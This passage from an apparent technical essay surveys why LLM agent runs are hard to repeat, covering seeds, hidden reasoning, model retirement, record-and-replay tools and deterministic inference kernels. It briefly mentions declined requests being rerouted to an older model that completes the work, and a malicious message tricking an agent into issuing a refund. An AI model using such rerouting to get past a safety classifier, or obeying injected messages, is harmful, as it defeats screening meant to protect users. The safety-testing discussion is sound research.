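To find out how much a seed helps, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They merged the answers into a tree in which each node is an opening that one or more answers share, such as a particular first twelve tokens. A node has one child if all the answers with that opening continue with the same token. If the answers continue in two ways, the node has two children, and the researchers call it a fork.

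About 95% of the nodes had a single child, 5% had two, and 0.2% had three or more, occasionally five or more. Most tokens came out the same in every run, and the variation was concentrated at a small number of decision points. The paper describes these points by their place in the tree and does not tabulate them by token number.

The 95% share of single-child nodes makes the service sound more repeatable than it was. Every two-way fork adds one more distinct answer, so a tree of 1,000 nodes in which 5% are forks contains more than 50 different answers. The 95% also includes nodes where no disagreement was possible, because once an answer has diverged from all the others, each of its remaining nodes has one child. It is therefore not the probability that the next token will repeat. The researchers do not report how many of the 1,000 answers matched from beginning to end, which an operator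 would want to know, and they give results for only one prompt.

Rinberg and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on their own machine with vLLM, and 99.8% of the nodes had one child. They conclude that much of the variation in 4o-mini comes from the conditions on OpenAI's servers. That is plausible given what is known about batch size, but the comparison changes the model as well as the server. Llama may have had fewer near-ties between possible next tokens on this prompt. The local run also still had a few forks, which shows that a private machine and a fixed seed are not always enough to make reruns identical.

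Any remaining chance that a call returns a different answer compounds over the many model calls in an agent's run. If each call returned an identical answer 99% of the time, and the calls were independent, a run of 40 calls would repeat in full about 67% of the time. At 90% per call, the run would repeat in full about 1.5% of the time.

### Reasoning that the customer cannot see

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer or issue a command. Customers pay for this reasoning but often do not receive it. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5, for example, although customers can ask for a summary. The agent's program instead receives a thinking block, which it must send back unchanged with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. On Opus 5.5, the text in these blocks is empty by default, and the short notes that the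 model writes between commands now arrive in the same blocks.

Customers therefore cannot check whether two runs used identical tokens. They can compare the visible text, the commands and perhaps the billed token counts, but two different chains of reasoning can have the same length and lead to the same command. When customers report an identical rerun, they usually mean that the agent took the same actions.

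Customers also cannot fix the amount of reasoning, because Fable 5.2 decides how much to think on each request and customers set only a general level of effort. Anthropic rejects requests that supply the beginning of the model's reply for it to complete, and requests that force it to use a tool. Either feature would have helped an engineer keep a rerun close to the original, by giving the model the opening of its recorded answer or by requiring the recorded tool. A provider could pause a model between two tokens, as Shanahan describes, but Anthropic's customers can stop and restart only between whole replies.

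At those points, restoring works fairly well. An engineer who has saved a conversation with its thinking blocks can send it back to the same model from the same account, and the model picks up its old reasoning. The blocks fail in other circumstances, sometimes without an error:

- From an unrelated account, Anthropic removes Fable 5.2's blocks before the model receives them and processes the request anyway. Another laboratory that reruns a published conversation would start from the same visible text without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic reports the removal only if the request includes a special header.
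- If the conversation moves to another model, that model may be unable to read the blocks. No other model except the closely related Mythos 5.2 can read those from Fable 5.2.
- If anything before a block has changed, including the instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message, the request fails. For an agent that gets its tools from an outside service, an update to that service's tool list can be enough.

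The second case can arise in the middle of a run. Fable 5.2 has classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and replies for dangerous content. Customers can have declined requests sent automatically to an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which then works without Fable's reasoning. Since the wording differs from run to run, a classifier could stop a rerun where it had let the first run through, and the older model would finish the work.

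The provider can also store the conversation. Normally an agent's program sends the whole history with every request, so the customer has a copy. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced message threads, an optional feature still in testing, which keeps the history on Anthropic's servers so that each request contains only what is new. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. A customer who uses threads without saving the messages elsewhere can't restore the conversation the next day.

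### Models that change or disappear

A run can be repeated only while the model is still available. In August 2026 Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1, and any request for it now returns an error. At the end of September Anthropic gave two months' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. Going by the dates in their official identifiers, Opus 4.1 had lasted a year and Sonnet 4.5 would last fourteen months. An agent built on Opus 4.1 may still have its files, saved conversations and exact prompts, but its operator can no longer run it.

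The software around the model can also be discontinued. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced in June 2026 that on 30 November it would shut down Agent Builder, a product some developers had used to build their agents. It suggested that they move to its other agent tools.

A model can also change while its name remains the same. The name chat-latest refers to the newest model in ChatGPT's paid plans, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company replaced that model on 24 November 2026 and will keep doing so regularly. An identical request sent to chat-latest on 23 November and again two days later therefore reached two different models. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models instead for commercial products, which helps until those models are retired.

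### The first view's reply

Defenders of the first view can answer that every obstacle here is a policy or a missing record, not a limit on what computers can do. The provider has the weights and the servers, so it could accept a seed, log the size of each batch and let customers read the model's reasoning.

Some obstacles to identical reruns can be removed. EigenAI, the verifiable service that Alves and colleagues described, already produces outputs that match bit for bit on the same type of GPU. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to Opus 4.1 after its retirement, so the model must still exist in working order. Providers could remove the other obstacles in similar ways, but most of these changes would help only with future runs.

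| What the customer lacks | What a provider could do | Whether that would recover a run from last month |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the random draws | Accept a seed, or return the one it used | Only if the provider stored the seed |
| Batch sizes, chips and software versions | Log them and share the log | Only if the provider logged them at the time |
| The text of the reasoning | Return it, or return a short code for comparing two runs | Possibly, if the customer or the provider saved it |
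| A conversation held on the server | Keep it for longer, or give the customer a copy | No, once the provider has deleted it |
| A retired model | Keep the weights and software, and run them on request | Yes, for the model itself |

The last column shows how much of the second view still holds after the reply. Logging is a policy choice, but if a run finishes without a log, a later change of policy cannot recover the missing numbers, and Cankaya's measurements suggest that they probably can't be inferred from the text. If an agent has been working for months through an ordinary commercial API, many of its past runs probably cannot be repeated exactly by anyone, including the company that served them.

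For future runs, the reply refutes a strong form of the second view, which holds that a hosted model's run cannot be repeated exactly. It also shows that premise 4 of the resettability objection is vague about who the operator is. A business that deploys an agent can restore the agent's files and conversation, but it cannot make the model repeat its outputs. The provider could do that if it kept the right records, but it usually has no access to the agent's files or to the other systems the agent works on. To rerun the whole agent exactly, both would have to prepare before the first run.

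Liu's version of the objection asks only whether some outside party could exempt the agent from its fate, so a capable provider might be enough to satisfy it. Versions based on what happens to agents in actual use get less support, because customers today can seldom repeat a run and providers give them little reason to expect that they will be able to. The second view barely affects agents that people run with open models on their own machines. These people choose the seed, can log every batch and can keep the weights for as long as they like, so they can meet the first view's conditions with enough effort.

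## Third view: a run can be replayed without repeating the computation

The first two views disagree about who can repeat a model's computation, but both assume that the computation must be repeated. Supporters of a third view think this is the wrong standard. With ordinary software, repeating a run bit for bit usually requires the same chip architecture and a model that its provider may retire. It also doesn't restore tools and websites that have changed since the run. An engineer who wants to know why an agent deleted a file needs the same sequence of steps, but not the same rounding errors.

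In one version of this view, a run is repeatable if someone can step through a log of it and get every action again, without repeating the computation bit for bit. In the other, an agent behaves the same way if it produces the same range of runs with the same probabilities.

### How replay from a record works

Most of the program around a model is ordinary code, which gives the same result from the same inputs. Variation enters at the boundaries, where the program calls the model or a tool, or reads something else from outside, such as the clock. An engineer who has saved what came back at every boundary can rerun the ordinary code with the saved results.

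Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a recorder of this kind for systems in which several agents work together. It works as follows:

1. During the original run, the recorder saves each request to the model or a tool, the result, and its place in the order of events.
2. For a replay, the engineer restarts the program with the same code, task and starting state.
3. When the program makes a request, the replay software compares it with the next request in the record.
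4. If the two match, the program receives the stored result and nobody calls the model or the tool. If they differ, the replay stops.

In a replay of the bug fix from the first section, the program would assemble its first context and receive the stored command to run the tests. Instead of running them, it would get the stored output, including the recorded time of 1.31 seconds, so the second context would match the original exactly.

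The whole run follows by induction over rounds. Let Sᵣ stand for the part of the state that the program itself holds. If Sᵣ is the same in the recording and the replay, and the record supplies the model's text Yᵣ and the observation Oᵣ, then

Aᵣ = Parse(Yᵣ) and Sᵣ₊₁ = Update(Sᵣ, Yᵣ, Aᵣ, Oᵣ)

give the same action and the same next state. The earlier induction for two models with the same seed needed equal contexts to produce equal logits. This one requires nothing of the model, which could be as random as one likes.

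It does require something of the program and the record. Luan and colleagues state four conditions:

1. The task, starting state, code and settings stay the same.
2. The program's own steps are deterministic, given the same state, input and boundary result.
3. The record contains every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
4. The replay software returns a stored result only after checking the position and content of the request, and it also checks each rebuilt step against the original.

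The third condition is the easiest to break. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a system that stored model responses. The system made no live model calls in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads with tools ran to the end, because it did not also supply stored tool results. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) tries to avoid such gaps by recording all of an agent's network traffic and replaying it with no outside connection. All 250 replays, from five workloads, reproduced the original faithfully. A network recorder would presumably still miss anything that doesn't cross the network, such as the program reading its own machine's clock.

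### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers the messages, decisions and order of events, but not the timing, memory addresses or network delays. A more serious gap is that replay does not repeat the agent's changes to its environment. When the replayed agent edits auth.ts, it receives the stored message that the edit succeeded, but the file on disk remains broken. This does no harm if the engineer only wants to read through the run, but if the engineer lets the agent continue live from that point, its next test will run on the unrepaired file.

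Luan and colleagues therefore add that the live part must not depend on a change that the replay did not make. An engineer can ensure this by replaying only a stretch of the run without lasting changes, by resetting the environment and safely making the changes again, or by restoring a saved copy of the service or machine.

They tested how much a partial record helps by trying to reproduce 536 failed runs on web tasks from three multi-agent systems in two ways, with three attempts each. Starting over reproduced the failure in 67.97% of attempts, even with the model's temperature set to zero. Replaying the record up to the faulty step and continuing live reproduced it in 80.78%. Every replayed step matched its record, so the misses came from the live part or from mistakes by the language model that judged whether two failures were the same. In one case, Wikipedia's server refused a request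 that it had answered in the original run.

In 71% of the cases, the record covered only two or three events before the fault, and replay did about 10 percentage points better than starting over. When the record covered at least nine events, replay did about 26 points better.

### Testing a fix against a recorded failure

Full replay can show how an accident happened but not whether a repair would have prevented it, because every result comes from the log. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) addresses this with cut-point replay, in which the engineer picks some boundaries to run live with new code and the results at all the others come from the log.

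In one of their examples, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of stock sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The engineer adds a limit to the tool that places orders. The test replays the model's mistaken instruction from the record, then runs the order tool and the next model call live. It fails with the old tool, which places the order again, and passes with the new one, which blocks the order. A conventional test that replaces every boundary with its recorded result would fail both versions, because it never runs the order tool and returns the recorded sale either way.

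The benchmark consists of six incidents of this kind, each made up of a model call, a tool call and another model call. In all six, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as changing a comparison sign. The cut-point tests detected 51 of them and the conventional tests none. Of the 141 that went undetected, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 changed only details that the tests are designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the original unsafe action through.

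Recording added 23 microseconds per boundary crossing, or 0.008% of a model call that takes 300 milliseconds. Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. These repetitions are weak evidence about real agents, because the benchmark simulated every model call with code that always gives the same answer. Chawla and Koul acknowledge this, and they also wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. The results support the mechanism but do not show how often it would work on a long run with loops and retries.

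Chronicle also checks matching less strictly than Luan and colleagues do. It counts how many times the program crosses each named boundary and raises an error if the count changes, so it can miss a reordering that leaves the counts the same. A call that the developer forgot to mark runs live and is not checked.

### When the record has no answer

In a full replay the model's replies come from the log, so the agent can make a new request only if the code has changed or a condition has failed. New requests are much more common when an engineer freezes the tools but lets the model run again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or a fixed policy for tool responses. Differences between live reruns can come from the agent or from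 changed data. A controlled replay isolates the agent, but stored responses alone are not enough for it. If the recorded agent looked up customer 17 and the new run asks about customer 18, no stored response matches the call. Khatchadourian concludes that such unmatched calls "need an explicit handling rule".

Engineers handle mismatches differently, and their choice affects what they can learn from a replay. Luan and colleagues stop at the first mismatch, which keeps invented responses out of the run but doesn't show what the agent would have done next. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) offers a strict mode, which stops and reports the first event that differs, and a permissive mode, which makes a fresh call and logs the response as part of a new run. The permissive mode lets the agent continue, but the new run then mixes recorded responses with new ones.

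*Firefly* (2026), a system for training and testing agents on recorded tool calls, uses a more elaborate rule. If a request is identical to a recorded one, the agent gets the recorded response. If nothing in the record resembles it, the agent gets an error. If the request is similar to recorded ones but not identical, a language model compares them. The model may return a real response if the requests mean the same thing, or write a new one if they differ in a small detail such as the file format. About 79% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. A run that includes any model-written response doesn't fully match a real environment, which may be acceptable in training but would mislead someone investigating an accident.

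### Sameness as a probability distribution

A record preserves one run, and that run may be unrepresentative. Luan and colleagues also repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. A perfect replay of any of the 54 would have shown a success every time, making it a poor guide to the agent's reliability.

The statistical branch therefore measures how often an agent does something, and the result depends on which parts of the runs are compared. In Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. On another task, the open model GPT-OSS 20B was more consistent in its sequence of tools, which it repeated in 92% of cases, than in its decision, which it repeated in 86%. *How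 Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, when each model ran 19 tasks ten times each, the choice and order of tools were more consistent than the details passed to them, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.69 out of 1.

Newer models still give different results when a run is repeated. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents using three current models analysed simulated financial data and decided whether it contained evidence that returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model.

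*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) combines the two branches to find which step caused a failure. Shah treats a run as one draw from a distribution. To test a step, the software keeps every earlier step as recorded, lets the model choose again at that step, and runs the agent forward many times. If the failure becomes much rarer, the step mattered.

Choosing again at an early, harmless step also changes all the later random choices, so that step can appear to matter too. Shah therefore blames the last step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. If a malicious message tricks an agent into issuing a refund, this should be the step where the agent decided to pay, rather than the step that issued the payment. The method found the planted cause in small artificial examples. The demonstrations used simulated tools, so it has not dealt with tools that have real side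 effects.

Rebuilding the earlier steps requires only a record, but Shah also wanted to measure how often a live model repeats its recorded actions. The software reports this as an action-match rate "rather than asserting reproducibility". The paper gives no figure for the rate, but it reports that a model on a local machine, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, replayed exactly. This result agrees with the first view's account of batch size.

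*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates uncertainty in a measured success rate from variation in the agent's behaviour. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten could have a true success rate from about 60% to 98%, so statistical tests need many runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and, for an agent that should succeed 90% of the time, requiring 80% success. With ten runs, an agent whose true rate has fallen to 70% would still pass about 38% of the time, and one still at 90% would fail about 7% of the time.

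### The case for keeping variability

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that engineers should preserve variation and measure it. They say a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, so forcing it to give a single answer hides most of what it can do, including harm. For most uses, they consider bitwise determinism less important than a stable distribution of answers and a stable meaning or outcome even when the wording changes.

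Their best argument concerns rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability q each time it samples. The chance of at least one harmful answer in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each independently sampled reply has a q = 1% chance of being harmful, a user who tries k = 16 times has about a 15% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. A tester who looks only at the greedy answer may see a safe reply and record no risk.

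The arithmetic is sound, but the experiments add less evidence than they seem to. Joshi and colleagues report that one small Llama model failed on 6% of attack prompts with greedy decoding and on 32% with eight samples, but they describe these figures as simulations. They also found that 17 models handled reworded questions better with sampling than with greedy decoding. However, each sampled result was a majority vote over ten answers, so some of the gain may come from voting.

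### The reply from the side of determinism

Deterministic inference doesn't require greedy decoding, although Joshi and colleagues often treat the two as the same. A server can sample at random from a seed and still repeat the result bit for bit. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a model server that does this. A safety tester could use such a server to draw 16 answers from 16 seeds, find the harmful one and generate it again on demand. This kind of determinism preserves the model's output distribution and makes rare outputs easier to study.

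Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise determinism is indispensable for debugging, for checking that a software update has broken nothing, and for some kinds of training, but they object to making it the default everywhere. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe similar needs for determinism in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*. A language model that grades other models should give the same answer the same grade. In a group of agents, a small change in one can spread to the others and make the fault hard to trace. Reinforcement learning also works better when the model computes the same probabilities in training as in use.

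Records meet some of these needs. Someone who wants to trace a fault through a group of agents can often use a log, as Luan and colleagues did. But a log of past grades doesn't make a grader consistent on new answers, and a training run constantly needs new computation.

The keeper of a record can also falsify it, which limits its value as evidence. Seyedkazemi Ardebili signs each record digitally so that later changes can be detected, but admits that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false one. If the inference repeats bit for bit, an outsider with the model and the server's settings can check a record by running the model on the recorded inputs and comparing the output with the recorded text. This check was the purpose of Cankaya's experiments.

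### Running again or inspecting the past

The word "replay" covers operations that differ in whether the agent does anything.

| Operation | Does the model compute? | Do its new choices affect the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay from a record | No | No |
| Replay with forced tokens | Yes | No |
| Cut-point replay or a fork | Only in the live part | Only in the live part |
| Rerun | Yes | Yes |

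A full replay is closer to inspecting a run than to repeating it, because the surrounding code executes but the model that chose the actions does not. Nakajima makes the same distinction about his own system. Its demonstration run of 103 model calls and 48 tool calls comes out identical every time because all the responses are read from files. He describes determinism as a property of rebuilding a state from an existing log, "never a claim that running the agent is reproducible". In *Proof of Execution* (2026), a scheme for checking agents' actions, a faithful replay likewise means only consistency with the recorded context, and implies nothing about the present state of the world.

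Replay with forced tokens is harder to classify. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the speed of different servers on the same agent workload. Greedy decoding did not give them a suitable workload, because 31 of 50 greedy runs of a single programming task got stuck in unproductive loops. They therefore made the model do all its usual computation but replaced each token it selected with the recorded one. The tools did not run, and the system waited as long as they had originally taken. This way, a small model can go through the steps of a run it could not have produced itself.

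The model computes here, but a different choice by the model would change nothing, so by one natural test the agent is not running again. Someone who identifies an agent with its computation could object to that test. If the same model ran under conditions that repeat every bit, the forced tokens would be the ones it would have selected anyway, and the computation would be the same as in a true rerun. The replay and the rerun would differ only in what would have happened if the model had chosen differently.

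A fork avoids this problem for part of the run. In Nakajima's system, an engineer can branch a 200-step run at step 150, rebuild the first 149 steps from the log without calling the model, and let the agent continue live. From step 150 on, the agent is running again by either test, and its actions may differ from those in the log.

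## Can inference be made bitwise reproducible in ordinary service?

An agent that continues live from step 150 will repeat its logged actions only if the server returns the same tokens for the same context. On the first view, one way to do this is to record the batch size at every forward pass and recreate it later. An engineer investigating a run can reserve a GPU and rebuild the old batches, but a server with live customers has to batch requests as they arrive.

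The alternative is to make each result independent of the batch, so that a request gets the same tokens whether the server is busy or quiet. Several teams have done this, so the first two views now differ mainly about how much it slows the service. A provider could offer determinism to everyone if the slowdown were a few percent, but if the service becomes several times slower, only laboratories will use identical reruns, as the second view expects. Published slowdowns range from about 4% more time per token to ten times the normal wait.

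### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to rewrite the kernels so that the order in which they add up one request's numbers never depends on the other requests. Operations that treat each number separately already meet this condition. Only normalization, matrix multiplication and attention need new code, because they compute sums.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. A fast kernel gives each list to one core, but when there are fewer lists than cores, it splits each sum to use the spare cores. The batch-invariant kernel leaves them idle, which adds little time because a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

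Besides split-K, a small batch can change the order of addition in matrix multiplication because fast libraries may switch to a different hardware instruction. Each instruction multiplies a tile of a certain size, so one built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32. Different instructions may also add numbers in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab compiled a single configuration and used it for every shape, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Gond and colleagues found a larger loss when they tested the lab's kernels on matrices of the size that Llama-3.1-8B uses. The kernels peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for NVIDIA's. The researchers attribute the gap to the missing split sums and some newer hardware features that the lab's code didn't use, so part of it reflects unfinished engineering.

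Attention is the hardest of the three, because the grouping of its additions also depends on how much of a request the server has already stored. The lab solves this by writing the new values into the store before the kernel starts, so that the kernel always reads one continuous list.

The length of that list causes a further problem. Each new token draws on everything before it, and one core would take a long time to process a long context, so fast kernels divide the stored values among several cores. They usually set the number of pieces and make the pieces equal in size.

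Suppose a kernel always splits the values it adds into four pieces. If the server processes the 1,000th token of a text by itself, the pieces end at positions 250, 500, 750 and 1,000. If the server processes the same token as part of a stretch that runs to position 1,200, the pieces end at 300, 600, 900 and 1,200. The 1,000th token does not draw on later ones, so the kernel adds the same 1,000 values for it both times. But it groups them differently, so the rounding can differ.

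A fixed piece size avoids this. With pieces of 256 values, the boundaries fall at 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, so the 1,000th token's values are always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Longer texts add more pieces without moving the earlier boundaries.

With all three replacements in place, the 1,000 identical requests that had produced 80 different answers all produced the same answer. The lab measured speed on one GPU running Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each. The normal version of vLLM took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel cut the deterministic time to 42 seconds, about 62% longer than normal.

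### Deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM

Two widely used model servers, SGLang and vLLM, have deterministic modes built on this work. An operator can turn on SGLang's mode with one option when starting the server. LMSYS reported that the mode caused an average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster of its three attention libraries. For example, 256 requests with 1,024 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens each took 44.1 seconds instead of 34.7.

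SGLang also had to change how it divides long prompts. Normally it fills each pass with up to 8,192 tokens, and a pass can end partway through a 2,048-token piece of a prompt, at a point that depends on the length of another user's prompt. In deterministic mode, it cuts prompts only at the boundaries between pieces.

Random sampling also needed a new method, because the results of PyTorch's standard sampling function depend on the batch. SGLang instead uses the request's seed to compute a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds each number to that token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each token has the same probability of being picked as in ordinary sampling.

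The 34% figure was measured on a fixed workload, with no new requests coming in. The slowdown is larger under live traffic, because a slower server falls behind as requests arrive. Gond and colleagues sent SGLang 12 requests a second and measured a median response time of 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode, against 2.15 seconds in normal mode. At 18 requests a second, the medians were 10.6 and 2.84 seconds.

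The most recent measurements, in *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), show even larger slowdowns. On two larger models, each spread over four H100s, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per output token as its normal mode, depending on the load, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. The most extreme results occurred because queues kept growing. In two bad cases retested at loads that each server could sustain, both deterministic modes still took at least twice as long as the paper's own method.

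These modes apply to the whole server, so one customer who needs determinism slows everyone. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests generated 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the 11 required determinism.

Even so, the guarantee does not always hold. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's seeded samples changed in all 20 of their tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or top-p. The samples stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. An operator can ensure this on a private server, but not on one that lets customers choose their settings.

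### Checking the tokens afterwards

LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, instead keeps the fast kernels and corrects their mistakes. It relies on the observations that rounding differences seldom change a token and that most kernels add in the same order whenever their input has the same shape. A server can therefore generate tokens quickly in batches of any shape, then check them in a pass whose shape never varies.

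Suppose the server has already settled on one token, t₀:

1. It generates three more in the ordinary way, t₁, t₂ and t₃, alongside other users' requests.
2. It feeds all four tokens back to the model in a single pass of fixed shape. For each position, this pass gives the token that should come next.
3. If the results agree with t₁, t₂ and t₃, the server keeps all three. It also keeps the fourth token that the checking pass produced.
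4. If the results disagree at t₂, the server keeps t₁, replaces t₂ with the checker's token, throws away t₃ and continues from there.
5. In either case, it replaces the stored attention values for the tokens it keeps with those from the checking pass, so that small errors cannot affect later tokens.

The customer sees only tokens that have passed the check. Every check yields at least one new token, so a request always finishes. When fewer tokens remain than the pass requires, the server pads the pass with dummy tokens.

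Checking takes little compute because a model reads many known tokens at once far more efficiently than it writes new ones. The server had to regenerate 6.81% of its output when it checked 32 tokens at a time, but 46.41% when it checked 256, because one early mismatch could discard a long stretch. It works best to check short stretches from several requests together, which keeps the pass efficient without requiring much regeneration.

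LLM-42 lets customers ask for determinism on individual requests, which slows the others only slightly. When 2% of requests were deterministic, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second.

Servers normally keep the attention values from one turn of a conversation and reuse them in the next, but LLM-42 can't because it adds numbers in a different order when reading a prompt than when generating. This matters for agents because they send their growing history with every model call. Over a run of 40 calls, the server would have to process the early messages repeatedly.

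Another way to keep the shape constant is to pad every batch to the same size, as Qi and colleagues' experiment suggested. *CoRun* (2026) develops this idea. According to Xin and colleagues, it processes each prompt alone and pads the batches that generate text to a fixed number of rows.

### Fixing the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues noticed that the deterministic modes are slower than they need to be. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, meaning that each one always adds a request's numbers in the same order. The results vary because the server picks a different kernel, or different settings for the same kernel, when the batch changes. SGLang and vLLM solve this by keeping one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which kernel and settings the server picks.

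Testing which kernels agree with each other isn't practical. The attention library alone has 18,472 configurations, and measuring each one once would occupy a machine with four GPUs for about 4.8 days. Detent analyses the selection rules instead:

1. An engineer writes the rules as a short program, marking the inputs that depend on the batch.
2. Software traces how those inputs reach the final choice and finds the smallest set of intermediate values that, if held constant, would block every path.
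3. A tuning program runs a sample of the expected traffic and finds the fastest permitted constants, typically in 10 to 20 minutes.
4. The server uses those constants for every request. If a batch arrives for which they would be invalid, it stops with an error and does not switch kernels.

For attention in Llama-3.1-70B, the rules involve 8,076 values, and holding three of them constant is enough.

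Xin and colleagues tested this by running the same request alongside different requests and in different positions in the batch, then comparing its output probabilities bit by bit. Detent passed every test on both models, while SGLang's normal mode failed 9 of 26 on Llama and 5 of 26 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, and its scores on school mathematics problems were statistically indistinguishable from those of SGLang's deterministic mode. It was also faster than LLM-42 in live traffic, even when LLM-42 made only 2% of the requests deterministic. However, LLM-42 was up to 2.6% faster at processing a fixed set of long documents if at most a fifth of them needed determinism.

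The low overhead depends on tuning the server's constants for the traffic it receives. With constants tuned for chat, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 4.17 times as long per token on a stream of long documents, and the median wait for the first token rose from 238 milliseconds to 4.75 seconds. Retuning the server may change its answers, because the outputs match only as long as the constants stay the same.

Detent shortens the record needed to repeat a run later because it replaces the batch sizes on Cankaya's list with a few constants per server. The other four items on the list must still match.

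Some models violate the assumption behind all these methods, that a request's answer depends mathematically only on its own input. To save memory, a server may store intermediate values in 8 bits, using a scale computed from the whole batch. Another user's text can then change the scale, so fixing the order of addition is not enough. Xin and colleagues say such models need a fixed scale or a separate scale for each token.

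### DeepSeek's kernels

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has built kernels for models much larger than those in these tests, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes them as deterministic and batch-invariant from end to end. DeepSeek released its two V4 models on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The larger, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to boringbot's *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*.

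For attention, DeepSeek could not let the fast library split one request's sum among cores in the usual way. Without splitting, cores sit idle whenever the requests don't fill them evenly. If each request takes one core on a GPU with 132, a batch of 140 fills every core once and leaves eight requests for a second round. DeepSeek therefore wrote two kernels. The first handles each request on a single core and is used for the full rounds. The second, used for the last round, spreads each request over several cores but adds in the same order as a single core would. These cores share fast memory to pass partial sums to each other.

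For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's library with its own, DeepGEMM, and mostly stopped splitting sums. It reports that, with further optimization, its kernels match or beat the usual split method "in most major scenarios". The technical report calls the overhead of batch-invariant attention "negligible" but gives no percentage. Detent also used DeepGEMM, and putting its matrix and communication kernels into SGLang's normal mode raised GPU time per token by only 0.6% to 2.8%. This makes DeepSeek's account of its matrix kernels credible, but its claim about attention has no such outside check.

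The atomic additions that make training hard to repeat occur mainly in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each weight. DeepSeek removed them by giving each core its own running total and then adding the totals in a fixed order.

### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels still return different results if an operator spreads the model over more GPUs. Some sums are then split across GPUs, and the number of GPUs determines which terms each one adds up. Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) fixed this by using the same pattern of additions for every arrangement of GPUs.

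The earlier sum of 1230, 4, 4 and 4 in the three-digit format came out differently on one core and on two, and the same happens with GPUs. Zhang and colleagues always add in pairs, and then add pairs of results:

(1230 + 4) + (4 + 4) → 1230 + 8 → 1240

One GPU can do all of this, two can do one bracket each and add the results, and four can hold one number each, exchange them, and add in the same pattern. The additions are the same in every case, so the rounding is too. The proof assumes that the number of GPUs is a power of two and that each gets an equal share.

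The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with a fixed random seed in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave an average of 12 different answers per problem, the batch-invariant kernels gave 7.87, and the new kernels gave one.

The full set of changes made responses take 56% to 135% longer on four GPUs. Much of the added time came from communication between GPUs, because the test machines lacked NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU link and the researchers had not optimized that step. The guarantee holds only among GPUs of the same type.

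### Making differences rarer

One other method reduces the rounding errors and another trains the model so that small errors matter less, both without controlling the order of addition.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested the simplest remedy, computing in 32-bit numbers instead of bf16. They ran a small reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems in 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With greedy decoding, the answer text varied between configurations for more than 90% of the problems in bf16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit.

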